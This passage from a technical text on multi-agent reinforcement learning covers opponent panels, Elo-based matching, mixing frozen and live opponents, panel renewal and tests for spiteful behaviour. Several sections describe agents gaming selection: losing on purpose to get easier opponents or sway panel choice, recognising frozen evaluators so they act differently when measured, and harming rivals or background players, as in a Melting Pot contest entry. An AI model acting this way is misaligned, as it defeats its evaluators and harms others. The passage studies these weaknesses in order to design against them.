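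*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the opponent. The agent, the language model Qwen2-7B-Instruct, played 1,000 matches against each opponent in each of six games. The weakest opponent moved at random. The strong ones used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each move, and ran between 5 and 1,000 simulations. The agent also played against itself.

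Before training, the agent won 56.6% of matches against random moves and about half against itself. Against tree search, its win rate fell from 35.2% with the fewest simulations to 5.4% with the most. Zhang and colleagues then trained a separate version of the agent on its matches against each opponent and tested each version against four other opponents, including GPT-4. The version trained on self-play improved most, from an average win rate of 32.2% to 50.1%.

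They attribute this to the variety of the data. Matches between unequal players contained fewer different actions because the stronger side kept winning in the same way. Resampling the data from the weakest tree-search opponent made the agent worse, whether the aim was to match the amount of data from self-play or the balance of good and bad actions. Neither method added new situations to learn from.

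The opponent in the best condition did not improve during training, although the researchers call that condition self-play. The agent played all the matches first and learned from the recordings afterwards, so in effect it faced a frozen copy of itself. The result supports using opponents of equal strength, which a frozen panel can provide.

Part of the penalty for strong opponents may come from the learning method, which counted an action as good only if the agent won more than half of the matches in which that action occurred. Against an opponent that wins 95% of the time, very few actions can pass this test, even if some are much better than others. Comparing each action with the agent's usual result against that opponent would give the agent more to learn from. The agent also improved by imitating matches between strong players, though less so when they were far above its own level.

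Strength alone doesn't explain every result. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent learned a card game by playing only against a scripted program called Smart. It then won 29.9% of its games against Smart, while an agent trained by self-play with the same algorithm won 32.5%. The difference is small, but training only against Smart did not produce the best results against Smart. The researchers suggest that the self-play agent benefited from meeting weak opponents early and stronger ones later.

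### Covering different strategies

In games where both sides can do well, opponents also differ in how they respond to cooperation and harm. Suppose agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The table shows three strategies' total payoffs against each of three possible panel members.

| Strategy | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Mean, one of each | Mean, with a second tit-for-tat |
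|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 500 | 104 | 100 | **234.7** | 202.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 300 | 99 | 233.0 | **249.8** |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 300 | 0 | 200.0 | 225.0 |

With one member of each kind, always defecting comes out slightly ahead, because it earns a lot from the member that never retaliates. Adding a second tit-for-tat program puts tit-for-tat well ahead. Both panels satisfy the zero-gain condition, but the first rewards agents for exploiting partners that never retaliate, and the agents may keep doing this in other settings. The proportions in a panel should therefore reflect the partners the agents will meet in use, with extra members for situations where the designer especially wants good behaviour.

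Candidate opponents can come from separate training runs with different algorithms, from different stages of those runs, or from simple scripts. A designer can also vary the candidates' objectives, as Villin and colleagues did by having their background agents give different weight to others' outcomes.

Agents with different origins can still behave alike. In Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' experiment, programs from independent runs came to perform more alike against each human-written opponent, while their code remained as varied as before. The researchers described each program by its list of results against those opponents. A designer can do the same for panel candidates by having them all play a common set of test agents. Two candidates with nearly identical lists are probably near-duplicates, and the designer can drop one.

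### How many opponents a panel needs

If the panel is a sample of the opponents an agent might meet, its average will differ somewhat from the average over all of them. Suppose an agent's results range from 0 to 1 and vary across opponents with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the designer draws *n* opponents at random, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

standard error = 0.2/√*n*

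This is 0.045 with 20 opponents and 0.022 with 80, so halving the error takes four times as many.

Luck within matches adds to the error. If results against the same opponent vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the agent plays each opponent *k* times, then

standard error = √(0.2²/*n* + 0.4²/(*nk*))

With 800 matches, playing 20 opponents 40 times each gives an error of 0.047, while playing 80 opponents 10 times each gives 0.026. More matches against the same 20 opponents could never bring the error below 0.045.

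A designer who doesn't know how much results vary can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any results between 0 and 1. It guarantees that an average over *n* random opponents misses the true average by *ε* or more with probability at most 2*e*^(−2*nε*²). To be within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the designer would need 185 opponents. If the standard deviation were known to be 0.2, about 16 would be enough under the usual normal approximation, so it is worth measuring the variation in a small trial before building a large panel.

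A panel that gives an accurate average score can still omit a rare but important type of opponent. If 5% of possible opponents use a certain strategy, the probability that a random panel includes none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for a panel of 20 and under 2% for a panel of 80. Adding a few such opponents by hand is more efficient than enlarging the panel, but the designer should report results against them separately or give them a low weight, because they would otherwise distort the average.

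These calculations assume that the agent didn't train on the panel. Once it has, the formulas no longer estimate how well it would do against other opponents, and the designer needs to draw a fresh sample.

There is less evidence about how many opponents an agent needs to learn well. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) describes language models that compete at solving mathematical problems. Every pool size tested gave better results than training a single model, and a pool of six did best. Axelrod's eight well-chosen opponents still included one that evolving strategies could exploit.

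### Comparing two agents on the same panel

Selection depends on differences between agents, which a designer can usually measure with a smaller panel. If two agents face the same opponents, a panel that happens to be difficult lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels in the difference between them.

Suppose two agents' results each vary across opponents with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between them is *r*. The standard error of the difference in their averages is

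standard error of the difference = 0.2 × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With *r* = 0.9 and 20 shared opponents, this is 0.02. If each agent faced its own random panel, the correlation would be zero, and the designer would need 200 opponents per agent for the same precision. He and colleagues compared versions of a model in a similar way, giving each the same 720 starting positions.

A shared panel reduces the error in comparing two agents only if they tend to find the same opponents difficult. If one does well where the other does badly, their scores are negatively correlated, and a shared panel gives a larger error than separate ones. A shared panel also doesn't cancel an advantage that only one agent has, such as a trick that works on a particular panel member.

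### Matching opponents to the learner

Since an agent learns most from opponents near its own level, a designer can include a wide range of strengths and change how often the agent meets each one. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, did this for a language model that learned to write better answers. Its opponents were three other models whose answers the researchers had generated in advance. A judge, also a language model, decided which of two answers was better. After each batch of comparisons, the method updated the learner's Elo rating and used it to choose the next opponents:

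probability of opponent *M* ∝ exp(−|*R* − *R_M*|/*T*)

Here *R* is the learner's rating, *R_M* is the opponent's, and *T*, the temperature, sets how strongly the method prefers close matches. The learner started at 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. The formula gives these starting probabilities for the three temperatures in the experiment:

| Temperature | Opponent rated 1400 | Opponent rated 1700 | Opponent rated 2000 |
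|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |
| 200 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 2000 | 38% | 33% | 28% |

The probabilities shift as the learner improves. At a temperature of 200, a learner rated 1700 would meet the middle opponent 69% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time.

The middle temperature worked best over the whole run. After 900 steps, the learner's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, was 51.3% at a temperature of 200 and 49.7% at 2000. At 20, it fell from 50.8% at step 700 to 43.6% at step 900. By then this learner was facing only the top-rated opponent and had probably overfitted to it. Zhao and colleagues blame the fall on that opponent getting worse, but its answers were stored in advance and couldn't change.

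The benefit of matching was modest. After 500 steps, the matched learner won 51.18% on a later version of AlpacaEval, the same as a learner trained only against the middle opponent. Its length-corrected score was higher (38.0% against 35.6%), but it did slightly worse on a test of conversation. However, a designer wouldn't know in advance that the middle opponent was a good choice.

The *Stackelberg* study also compared ways of choosing opponents. Moving gradually towards harder opponents gave a score of 0.878, always choosing the closest match gave 0.875, and concentrating on the most distant opponents gave 0.861. Moving from harder to easier opponents gave 0.865, but that run lasted eight rounds and the others only two, so the ranking is uncertain.

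Matching creates a problem for anchored selection because scores aren't comparable between agents that face different opponents. Suppose two equally good agents each win 80% of matches against the weaker half of the panel and 40% against the stronger half. An agent that plays three quarters of its matches against the weaker half averages 70%, while one that plays three quarters against the stronger half averages 50%. An agent could also raise its score by losing on purpose until the method gave it easier opponents. A designer can avoid both problems by using matched opponents only for learning and calculating the selection score from separate matches in which every agent plays each panel member equally often.

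The designer also needs to fix the opponents' ratings before training, like their weights. If the ratings changed after every match with any of the rivals, agent A could deliberately lose to a panel member to raise that member's rating, which would change how often agent B trains with it.

Matching works only while the panel contains a suitable opponent. Once an agent beats the strongest member nearly every time, choosing that member more often doesn't help. The designer then has to add stronger frozen agents or let the agent train partly against live ones.

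## Mixing frozen and live opponents and renewing the reference population

Designers often have agents play some matches against frozen opponents and others against their current rivals. The rivals keep improving, while the frozen opponents stop agents from forgetting how to handle strategies no longer in use. But if the matches against current rivals count towards a relative score, agents regain part of the benefit of harming those rivals.

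### The gain from harm under a mixed score

Suppose a designer gives the anchored score a weight of *L*, from 0 to 1, and gives the remaining weight to a live score relative to the rivals' average:

score of *i* = *L* × (return with frozen agents) + (1 − *L*) × (return with rivals − rivals' average return)

The formulas below extend the earlier one for relative scores and don't come from a published study. They assume that an agent harms one opponent per match and loses *c* by doing so, whether the opponent is frozen or live. In a live match, the victim is one of *N* − 1 rivals and loses *h*. The formulas also assume that nobody retaliates and that the harm doesn't affect what anyone learns.

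If agents can tell frozen opponents from live ones, an agent can zap only in live matches. Its anchored score then stays the same, so

gain from harm = (1 − *L*)(−*c* + *h*/(*N* − 1))

A larger *L* shrinks this gain but can't change its sign. If agents can't tell the difference, an agent with a habit of zapping also zaps frozen opponents. It pays *c* in those matches and gets nothing for it, which gives

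gain from harm = −*c* + (1 − *L*)*h*/(*N* − 1)

This reaches zero when *L* = 1 − *c*(*N* − 1)/*h*. For the orchard zap, which takes 1 from the agent that uses it and 10 from its target, the threshold with four agents is 0.7.

| Anchored share (*L*) | Gain if agents can tell | Gain if agents can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.33 | +2.33 |
| 0.5 | +1.17 | +0.67 |
| 0.7 | +0.70 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.23 | −0.67 |
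| 1 | 0 | −1 |

A designer should stay well above the threshold, because agents may recognise some frozen opponents. Suppose an agent recognises a fraction *q* of them and holds back in those matches. At *L* = 0.7 its gain is 0.7*q*, so any recognition makes zapping worthwhile. At *L* = 0.9, zapping is worthwhile only if the agent recognises more than about 74% of its frozen opponents.

Cut-offs also require a larger anchored share. Suppose the designer ranks agents by a weighted average of their anchored and live returns, and the agents can't tell frozen opponents from live ones. At *L* = 0.7, zapping one rival in every live match lowers that rival's score by 3 and the attacker's by 1, so the attacker can overtake a rival who was almost 2 points ahead. To prevent this, *L* must be at least 1 − *c*/*h*, or 0.9 for the zap, however many agents take part.

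Frozen agents that retaliate reduce the share of frozen matches a designer needs. If each frozen victim zaps back once, the attacker loses 11 points per zap in a frozen match instead of 1, and the threshold for four agents under the relative score falls from 0.7 to 0.175. But retaliation also gives agents a stronger reason to learn which opponents are frozen.

### PopRL and repeated rock-paper-scissors

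Lanctot and colleagues used a mixture of this kind in their rock-paper-scissors benchmark. Its 43 bots come from contests in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock. The strongest, Greenberg, predicts its opponent's next move in many ways and follows whichever method has worked best so far. To do well across 1,000 rounds, an agent has to find the pattern in its opponent's moves without showing one of its own.

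The PopRL method trains two agents at the same time. Before each match, an agent draws the other learner as its opponent with probability *p*, or a random one of the 43 frozen bots with probability 1 − *p*. The agent's neural network is also trained to predict which of the 44 possible opponents the agent is facing.

The table compares the best PopRL setting with agents that used the same basic learning algorithm, IMPALA, and with the two strongest bots. The worst loss is the agent's average loss to whichever of the 43 bots beat it by the most.

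| Agent | Average result per match | Worst loss | Average minus worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA, trained only against another learner | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| IMPALA, trained only against the bots | About 220 | Not reported | Not reported |
| PopRL, trained against both | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Iocainebot | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |

The PopRL agents won far more from the bots than the agent trained only against another learner did, and were almost as hard to beat. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the PopRL agents were also trained to identify opponents.

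PopRL also scored its 258 against the same bots it trained on. When Lanctot and colleagues trained IMPALA on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, it won only 120 to 130 points per match. Training to identify opponents raised scores against unseen bots by about 11 to 16 points. PopRL would probably do much worse against new opponents too.

Teaching agents to recognise their opponents does no harm in rock-paper-scissors, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. In the orchard, an agent that recognised its opponents could zap its rivals and leave the frozen agents alone. Mixing frozen and live opponents would then remove the gain from zapping rivals only if the live matches stopped counting altogether.

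### Restricted Nash Response

PopRL borrows from the restricted Nash response, a method for poker described in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007). Suppose a player has modeled an opponent's strategy from its old games, but the opponent may have changed since. The player could choose a best response, the strategy that wins most against the model, and risk losing badly if the model is wrong. Or it could play a Nash equilibrium strategy, which is safe in a two-player constant-sum game but gives up most of the winnings from a weak opponent.

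The method finds a compromise by solving a modified game. With probability *L*, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise it plays freely and tries to win. The player doesn't know which case applies, so it needs one strategy for both. At *L* = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at *L* = 1 it is a best response to the model. (Johanson and colleagues write *L* as *p*, while Lanctot and colleagues use *p* for the chance of a live opponent.)

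Johanson and colleagues prove that no equally safe strategy wins more against the model. Let *v* be what the player would earn at equilibrium, and let *ε* be the most that its restricted response can fall short of *v*. A free opponent causes the whole shortfall, so the response earns

*L* × (result against the model) + (1 − *L*)(*v* − *ε*)

Any other strategy that never falls short by more than *ε* earns at least *v* − *ε* against the free opponent. If it also did better against the model, it would earn more in total than the restricted response, which is impossible because the restricted response is already the best reply in the modified game.

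They tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em against seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy. For each program, they chose the probability so that the response could lose at most about 100 units per hand, where a unit is a thousandth of a small bet. The table shows the results for a weak program called A60.

| Strategy | Result against A60 | Average against all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|
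| Best response to the model of A60 | +2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted response to the same model | +582 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | +56 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 units, so A60 played very badly. Even so, every best response designed for another program lost to it. The restricted responses were much more reliable, though their advantage over near-equilibrium play was small. Their averages ranged from 43 to 78, and three of the seven were below the near-equilibrium strategy's 56.

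The player has to trade winnings against safety only because it can't see which kind of opponent it faces. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) makes this explicit by starting the game with a random event that only the opponent observes. If the player could observe it too, it would play a best response in one case and an equilibrium strategy in the other. PopRL agents can come close to this because they have 1,000 rounds to work out whom they are playing, which may be why they combine high winnings with small losses.

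The balance can also change over time. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a poker agent that updates its model of an unknown opponent after each hand and adjusts its restricted responses according to its confidence.

The safety guarantee doesn't carry over to games where both sides can do well. In poker, a free opponent gains by finding the player's weaknesses. A live rival in the orchard may pick apples instead, so an agent that does well against it could still be easy to exploit.

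### Proportions in league training

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, mixed frozen and live opponents on a much larger scale. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of twelve learning agents that regularly added frozen copies of themselves. Over 44 days, the league created almost 900 players. It had three types of learning agent:

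- Three main agents played frozen players, meeting those that beat them most often more frequently. With a fixed probability, they played a current main agent instead.
- Three main exploiters played only the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters played frozen players from the whole league, to find weaknesses that many of them shared.

In a smaller experiment with only main agents, Vinyals and colleagues compared different mixtures of opponents. They measured strength by an Elo rating against test agents, and forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions.

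| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Live only | 1519 | 46% |
| Frozen only, with difficult ones more often | 1273 | About 70% |
| Half live, half frozen | 1540 | 71% |

The half-and-half mixture kept the strength gained from live play and avoided most of the forgetting. OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2, used a smaller frozen share, playing about 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against past ones.

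*Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) explains why the choice of opponents matters more in some games than in others. If results depend only on skill differences, whatever an agent learns against one opponent also helps against the rest. In a game with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat rock players makes an agent worse against scissors players, so the lessons from a mixture of opponents can cancel out.

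They also distinguish trainers, the agents that supply a learner's experience, from evaluators, which measure its performance. Live rivals could therefore serve as trainers while only a frozen panel determines the selection score, but agents could still benefit by damaging their rivals' training.

Separating frozen from live opponents matters more if agents become better at recognising their opponents' strategies, because this ability could help them treat the two differently. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* adds opponent modelling to an AlphaStar-style league, so that agents respond more to an opponent's strategy during a match.

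### Ways to renew the panel

Even when only the frozen panel counts for selection, its members eventually become too easy. The simplest remedy is to divide training into epochs, keep the panel fixed within each epoch, and replace some members between epochs. Scores from the same epoch are comparable, but a drop in score from one epoch to the next may only mean that the new panel is harder.

| Source of new members | When scores are comparable | Agents' influence on future opponents |
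|---|---|---|
| None; the panel never changes | Throughout the run | None |
| Outside agents, chosen and dated in advance | Within an epoch, and across epochs after rescoring | None |
| Outside agents, chosen because current agents find them hard | Same | Some, through the choice |
| Snapshots of current rivals, added immediately | Only until the next snapshot | Strong |
| Snapshots of rivals, added after a delay | Within an epoch, and across epochs after rescoring | Weaker, but it can persist |

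Snapshots are convenient because new ones improve as the agents do. In Han, Xiong and colleagues' *TStarBot-X* (2020), a StarCraft project with far less computing power than AlphaStar, each agent added a copy of itself to the league about every 12 hours. But the range of strategies in such a league also depends on the agents. In several attempts to reproduce AlphaStar's method on this smaller scale, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few types of unit.

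Han and colleagues restored variety by starting new exploiters from models trained to imitate different groups of human games. These exploiters kept learning inside the league, so they weren't a frozen outside panel, but they added strategies that the league was not finding by itself.

Delaying the snapshots helps only to the extent that an agent's descendants change before its snapshot joins the panel. If an agent has a 50% chance of surviving each epoch and its snapshot joins four epochs later, the agent has only a 6% chance of still being there to benefit. But selection acts on lines of copies, and in a population of constant size an agent leaves one descendant on average, however long the delay. If the snapshot favours agents that open with a certain signal, the descendants may still use that signal and so benefit.

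Outside agents avoid the problem if the designer chooses them without looking at the rivals' results. If the designer picks the candidates the rivals find hardest, agent A can lose on purpose to a candidate that agent B does especially badly against, so that the candidate is chosen. A safer source is a companion run with the same settings but no contact with the rivals. It would supply snapshots of roughly the right strength, but would require up to twice as much training. Snapshots should go only from the companion run to the rivals, because otherwise the rivals could influence the companion run and therefore their own future opponents.

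The timing of a panel change can also depend on the rivals. Suppose the designer changes the panel once twelve agents reach an average score of 0.85. One agent can delay the change by doing badly, but it must lower its own score by 0.12 to lower the average by 0.01. Fixing the dates in advance removes even this influence, but the changes may come too early or too late.

### How much progress a change of panel can undo

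Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for a similar problem in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. In their system, AI agents improve by editing their own code, while AI evaluators grade the results, for example by reviewing papers or checking proofs. One evaluator stays frozen for an epoch, after which a challenger can replace it only by scoring higher on a test that always includes a fixed set of labelled examples.

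Some tests also contain a pool of outputs that the previous evaluator accepted, and challengers earn credit for rejecting them. Because this pool changes between epochs, an evaluator could win on the old test and do worse on the new one. If *Q_j* is an evaluator's true score on the test in epoch *j*, the bound is

*Q*_(*j*+1)(winner) ≥ *Q_j*(incumbent) − 2*η_j* − *δ_j*

The three terms on the right are:

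- **The incumbent's score, *Q_j*(incumbent).** The incumbent is always a candidate, so with perfect measurement and an unchanged test, the winner would score at least as much.
- **Measurement error, 2*η_j*.** Each estimate is within *η_j* of the true score. A challenger that the test overrates by *η_j* can therefore beat an incumbent that the test underrates by the same amount, even if the challenger is up to 2*η_j* worse.
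- **Drift, *δ_j*.** This is the largest change in any candidate's true score when the test changes.

The bound concerns evaluators, but the same reasoning applies to agents and a panel of opponents. Let *Q_j* be an agent's average return against panel *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the designer replaces four of 20 members, each agent's average can change by at most 4/20, so the drift is at most 0.2.

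Suppose each agent plays each member 20 times, and results against the same opponent have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error over 400 matches is then 0.02. Allowing three standard errors gives *η_j* = 0.06, so the two error terms total 0.12 + 0.2 = 0.32. If the incumbent's true score is 0.70, the winner will very probably score at least 0.38 on the new panel.

This worst case is loose because it assumes that some agent scores perfectly against the retiring members and zero against the new ones. If replacing the members moves no agent's average by more than 0.05, the total falls to 0.17. Replacing one member at a time doesn't improve the guarantee, since four changes of 0.05 also add up to 0.2 and each round of selection adds measurement error. Over many epochs the possible losses can exceed the whole scale, so the bound is useful for judging a single panel change but can't guarantee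 progress over a long run.

The bound also assumes that the incumbent stays the same while the designer compares it with the challengers. Co-trained agents keep learning and may get worse, so the designer has to save a frozen copy of the best one and keep it as a candidate.

There is some evidence that renewal helps. In one experiment by Iacob and colleagues, an AI reviewer never changed, and an AI writer eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted, so acceptance could no longer be used for selection. In another, agents designed rewards for teaching a simulated robot to walk, and the researchers added harder obstacles after 20 and 50 evaluations. On an unseen jumping task, the resulting agents scored 0.365 on average, compared with 0.306 when the walking task stayed the same. All five runs with the added obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without them.

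Five runs per method is a small sample, and the main coding result is even weaker. The system with changing reviewers solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the system without them solved 21 (75.0%).

### A worked renewal schedule

Suppose twelve co-trained agents face a panel of 20. The designer could renew it as follows:

1. Before the run, train outside agents separately, remove near-duplicates and sort the rest by strength. Put 20 in the first panel, divide the others into batches of four, and give each batch an entry date.
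2. During an epoch, compare agents only by their scores on the current panel.
3. At the end of the epoch, pause learning. Play every agent 20 times against each panel member, and save a frozen copy of the best agent.
4. Replace the four members that have served longest with the next batch.
5. Play the twelve agents, and the saved copies from earlier epochs, against the four new members.
6. Recalculate every score on the new panel, then resume learning.

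Rescoring takes 80 matches per agent instead of 400, because results against the 16 remaining members are still valid. Similarly, when Iacob and colleagues replace an evaluator, they delete only the records that depended on it. When they kept the outdated records in one experiment, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, and new evaluators eventually stopped replacing old ones. Old results can be reused only for frozen copies. An agent that has learned anything since its last matches has to play the whole panel again.

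In the example below, X is a copy saved in an earlier epoch, and Y is the best current agent.

| Average return | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Against the 16 remaining members | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Against the four retiring members | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Against the four new members | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| **Score on the old panel** | **0.740** | **0.736** |
| **Score on the new panel** | **0.660** | **0.708** |

If the designer compared Y's new score of 0.708 with X's old score of 0.740, the agents would seem to have become worse. Rescoring X shows that Y is ahead by 0.048 on the new panel. The two are almost equal on the old panel, so most of Y's advantage comes from the new members. If the designer no longer had a copy of X, they could still compare the two roughly on the 16 remaining members, 0.70 against 0.72.

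Rescoring takes little compute if the designer saves one agent per epoch, but much more if every past result has to be redone. Suppose a run includes 12,288 matches and the designer renews the whole panel after every 1,000. Repeating all earlier matches each time would add 78,000 matches. Iacob and colleagues double the time between changes, which would keep the number of repeated matches below 24,576. They also rescore an old agent only when the search returns to it. But with doubling intervals, the panel changes least often late in the run, so each later panel has to cover a wider range of strength.

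## Testing for harmful behaviour that remains

A training scheme can meet the zero-gain condition in theory and still produce agents that harm others. The designer may have overlooked a way that agents gain from harming rivals, such as shared training. Agents may harm the reference population, whose losses don't lower the agents' scores. Or they may have become spiteful and harm others even when they gain nothing by it. A zap looks the same in each case, so a designer needs tests to distinguish these causes.

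### An action that only harms

The orchard zap is a poor test action because an agent may use it to clear a path to the apples. A designer can add a better one, here called a drain, which takes 10 points from another agent and has no other effect. As with the deduction in Oesterheld's tournament example, the victim doesn't notice and keeps picking apples as before.

Experiments with people have used similar choices. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants received 40 tokens and could spend up to 20 of them. Each token spent destroyed 5 of another person's tokens and gained the spender nothing. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) made the harm free and hid it from the victim.

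Agents also need a blank action, which carries the same penalty as a drain but has no other effect. Learning agents try actions at random and may keep useless habits, so some drains will be accidental. The excess, which is the number of drains minus the number of blanks per match, corrects for this.

Suppose each population has six agents and plays two-player matches. By the earlier formula for relative scores, an agent that drains every opponent once gains the following:

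| Selection score | Free drain | Drain that costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Live, relative to the rivals' average | +2 | +1 |
| Anchored | 0 | −1 |

The test compares populations that differ only in this score:

1. Start a live and an anchored population from the same parameters. In both, agents train with their rivals, and the learning reward is an agent's own return.
2. At fixed intervals, pause learning and have every agent play its five rivals and a frozen panel. Replace the lowest-ranked agent with a copy of the highest. Rank the live population by the matches with rivals and the anchored population by the matches with the panel.
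3. After training, freeze all the agents and have each play 200 matches against a held-out panel.
4. Count drains and blanks in those matches and in the last training matches between rivals.
5. Repeat with new random seeds, and do the whole experiment with both a free drain and one that costs 1 point.

When draining does not lower an agent's own score, nothing in the anchored scheme discourages it. Use of the drain and use of the blank may each rise or fall by chance, so the excess of drain use over blank use should average about zero over many runs. A consistent excess would mean that draining benefits the agent in a way the designer missed, or that the agents have come to favour it for another reason. When draining takes a point from the agent that does it, learning discourages it in both populations, and only live selection favours it.

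Learning may be the stronger of the two influences. If drains are rare in the live populations too, the experiment can't show whether anchoring prevents harm, because there was little harm to prevent. The designer should then add populations whose learning reward is also relative, to check that the test can detect harm when training clearly rewards it.

The designer can first run a quicker check by copying a trained agent, adding a script that makes the copy drain every opponent once, and recalculating its rank. If the rank improves, the scoring still rewards harm, whether or not any agent has discovered this. To find gains that come through shared training, the designer must let the rivals train with the scripted copy before ranking them.

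### Sample size and pass criterion

The runs are the sample, not the agents or the matches. Selection fills a population with copies, so six agents from one run may all have inherited a single agent's habit. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two conditions at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per condition is about

*n* = 16σ²/Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 0.15 drains per match and the designer wants to detect a difference of 0.2, this gives nine runs. Ten would allow for having to estimate σ from a small sample. Two scores and two prices then require 40 runs.

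Averages can mislead if runs go to extremes. Kimbrough and Reiss found that most people either avoided harming others or did as much harm as they could, and that most were consistent over repeated trials. Selection could push whole populations to similar extremes, so the designer should also count the runs in which draining became common. With ten runs per condition, five such runs under live scoring and none under anchored scoring would be just enough for statistical significance.

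Finding no significant difference between drains and blanks isn't a pass, since a small, noisy experiment would also find none. The designer should fix two requirements in advance for the drain that costs a point:

- The excess is clearly higher in the live runs than in the anchored runs, which shows that the test works.
- In the anchored runs, the upper 95% confidence limit for the average excess is below a set margin, for example 0.05 per match.

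Suppose ten anchored runs have an average excess of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The upper limit is 0.01 + 1.83 × 0.05/√10, or 0.039, so the scheme passes. The result still can't rule out an occasional bad run. If draining takes over in none of the ten runs, the true chance of it happening in a run could be as high as 26%. Lowering that 26% to below 5% would take 59 runs without a failure.

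When a scheme fails, the place where the drains occur suggests the reason.

| Where agents drain more than they press the blank | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Mainly against rivals in training | Harming rivals still pays, probably through shared training |
| Mainly against panel members | The score includes the panel's returns, for instance as a margin |
| Mainly against opponents that harmed them first | Retaliation or punishment |
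| Against everyone, including the held-out panel | A general habit, or spite |

The distinction between punishment and other harm matters because the scoring rule can change one without changing the other, as wider competition did in the experiment by Cason and colleagues.

### Harm to the reference population

The zero-gain condition protects only rivals. The focal per-capita return leaves out the background players' returns, so an agent can treat them in any way that helps it. In the eight-player match from earlier, suppose a focal player gains 2 points by zapping a background player, who loses 10. The focal mean rises from 10 to 10.33, but the total for all eight players falls by 8.

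In a constant-sum game, the score rewards such losses directly. If all the returns add up to *T*, then

focal mean = (*T* − background players' total)/*m*

With six focal players, every point that the background players lose adds a sixth of a point to the focal mean, even when the background players are frozen.

The 2023 Melting Pot contest shows what can happen when people optimise a score of this kind. Trivedi and colleagues defined social welfare as the total return of all players and chose scenarios in which agents could do well while promoting it, but they ranked teams by focal return alone. The ranking was precise, with 80 episodes per submission in each hidden scenario and little overlap between the teams' 95% confidence intervals.

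Afterwards, the organisers compared focal and background returns for the top 12 teams. Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, especially when the teams had written their agents' rules by hand. In one recorded match in Territory: Rooms, a game about claiming walls, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

The winning team wrote rules for this. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began that game by turning and firing a beam in a fixed sequence. They took any neighbour that didn't do the same to be a background player and tried to get it within range of the beam. Another leading team, which combined learning with strategies set in advance, planned to have its agents mark themselves in the berry game by turning blue, an unpopular colour, but a mix-up between the codes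 for red and blue spoiled the plan.

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't accounted for hand-written rules. But the contest doesn't show that learned agents are safe. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that initially cooperative language models became opportunistic under ordinary reinforcement learning and could exploit even advanced models from outside the training run.

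A low background return isn't always a sign of aggression. Some of the contest's background players in Territory: Rooms were aggressors, so a focal agent might zap them in self-defence. Others did nothing, so harm to them can't be defensive. A designer should report scenarios with aggressive background players separately from those with passive ones. The background return also needs a baseline, such as what the same players earn when more background agents fill the focal places.

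### Reporting, limiting or scoring the background return

Trivedi and colleagues propose studying the background return as a secondary measure, partly because it could indicate how trained agents might affect people. Reporting it doesn't make the agents less competitive, but it also doesn't change what training rewards, so it helps only if someone rejects agents based on it.

A designer can turn the measure into a rule by setting a floor on the background players' returns. Suppose the two background players in the example normally earn 10 points each, and the designer rejects any agent that brings their average below 9. The two can then lose a combined 2 points per match on average, which allows one zap every five matches. A floor on each match would forbid even that, but it would also reject harmless agents whose background players had bad luck. A floor barely weakens agents that can score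 well without harming anyone. In a constant-sum game, however, it limits how much agents can score. If the eight returns always added up to 80, a floor of 9 would cap the focal mean at 10.33.

The designer can also add the background return to the score:

score = focal mean + *w* × background mean

The weight *w* has to be high enough to discourage zapping but low enough to allow ordinary competition, such as picking an apple that a background player would have picked.

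| Act by one focal player | Focal mean | Background mean | The score falls if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaps a background player and gains 2 | +0.33 | −5 | *w* is above 0.07 |
| Picks an apple a background player would have had | +0.17 | −0.5 | *w* is above 0.33 |

A weight of 0.2 would therefore stop the zapping but not the competition for apples. If each agent received its own return instead of the focal mean, both thresholds would be six times as high. But all rivals in a match would have the same background mean, so an agent that zapped a background player would still move ahead of its groupmates. Putting only one rival in each match avoids this.

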